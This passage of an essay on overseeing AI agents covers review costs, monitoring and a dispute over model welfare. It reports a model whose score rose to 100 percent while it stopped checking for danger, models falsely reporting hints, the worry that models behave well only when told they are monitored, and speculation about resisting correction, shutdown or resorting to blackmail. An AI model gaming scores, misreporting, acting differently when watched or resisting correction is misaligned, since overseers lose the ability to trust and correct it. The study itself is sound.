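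Human approval adds delay. If a company's AI agent sends 1,000 claims a day for review and each review takes five minutes, the company needs more than 83 hours of reviewers' time a day. Four reviewers working eight hours each provide only 32 hours, so the company must either let a backlog grow or cut each review to less than two minutes, which removes much of the value of requiring approval.

Oversight can also improve a model's score while the model stops doing the work the score is meant to reflect. Malenfant used an automated method to rewrite the instructions of a model called Muse Spark 1.1 so that it would score better in the game about hidden dangers. Its success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, but it almost stopped paying to check for danger, which it had done 51 percent of the time before the rewrite. It had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one.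 When Malenfant removed that pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5 percent, and reversing the pattern lowered it to zero. A supervisor who saw only the 100 percent score would have thought the model was checking perfectly.

Demands for disclosure can do similar harm. When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68 percent of questions that contained none. In a separate comparison, the same instruction reduced accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 percent.

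If a company announces monitoring in every prompt, even months of clean audits can't rule out that the model behaves well only when a prompt mentions monitoring. Strickland's supervisors had the same problem. Running some harmless tasks without the notice would help, though the model might still recognise them as tests. The small difference Mehta found is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that, at least for this kind of disclosure, watched models behaved much like unwatched ones.

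### The dispute over considerate treatment

In August 2025, Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. When announcing the feature, Anthropic said it was only for rare, extreme cases and that the company was highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Anthropic also has a practical reason to treat its models considerately. It hopes, as it explains in its constitution for Claude, that a model acting from security will use better judgement than one acting from fear.

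Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, objects to this kind of concern for models. In his essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he argues that there is no evidence that AI systems are conscious, and calls work on model welfare premature and dangerous. He has also warned that telling models during training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

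The human evidence partly supports Anthropic's practical argument, because many people reciprocate considerate treatment. It also shows that consideration can't replace control, because opportunists exploit trust, but the two can be combined. In Greenberg's study, the company's president cut pay but explained the cut with sympathy. The insurance company could likewise forbid its staff to abuse the model and explain its rules, while still checking every payment.

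That doesn't answer Suleyman, who worries about what a model learns in training. A model that learns that its interests count might also learn to defend them, for example by resisting correction or shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs made a model less likely to blackmail people. But they didn't separate the effect of the documents' content about the model's welfare from the effect of everything else in them.

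A developer could test both claims by training two copies of a model on the same documents, plus passages about the model's welfare for one copy and unrelated passages of equal length for the other. If Suleyman is right, the copy trained on the welfare passages should resist correction more often. If Anthropic's practical argument is right, that copy should work more carefully when nobody mentions a check. Both could be true. Neither result would settle the moral question, because if models can suffer, cruelty toward them would be wrong even if it didn't affect their work.
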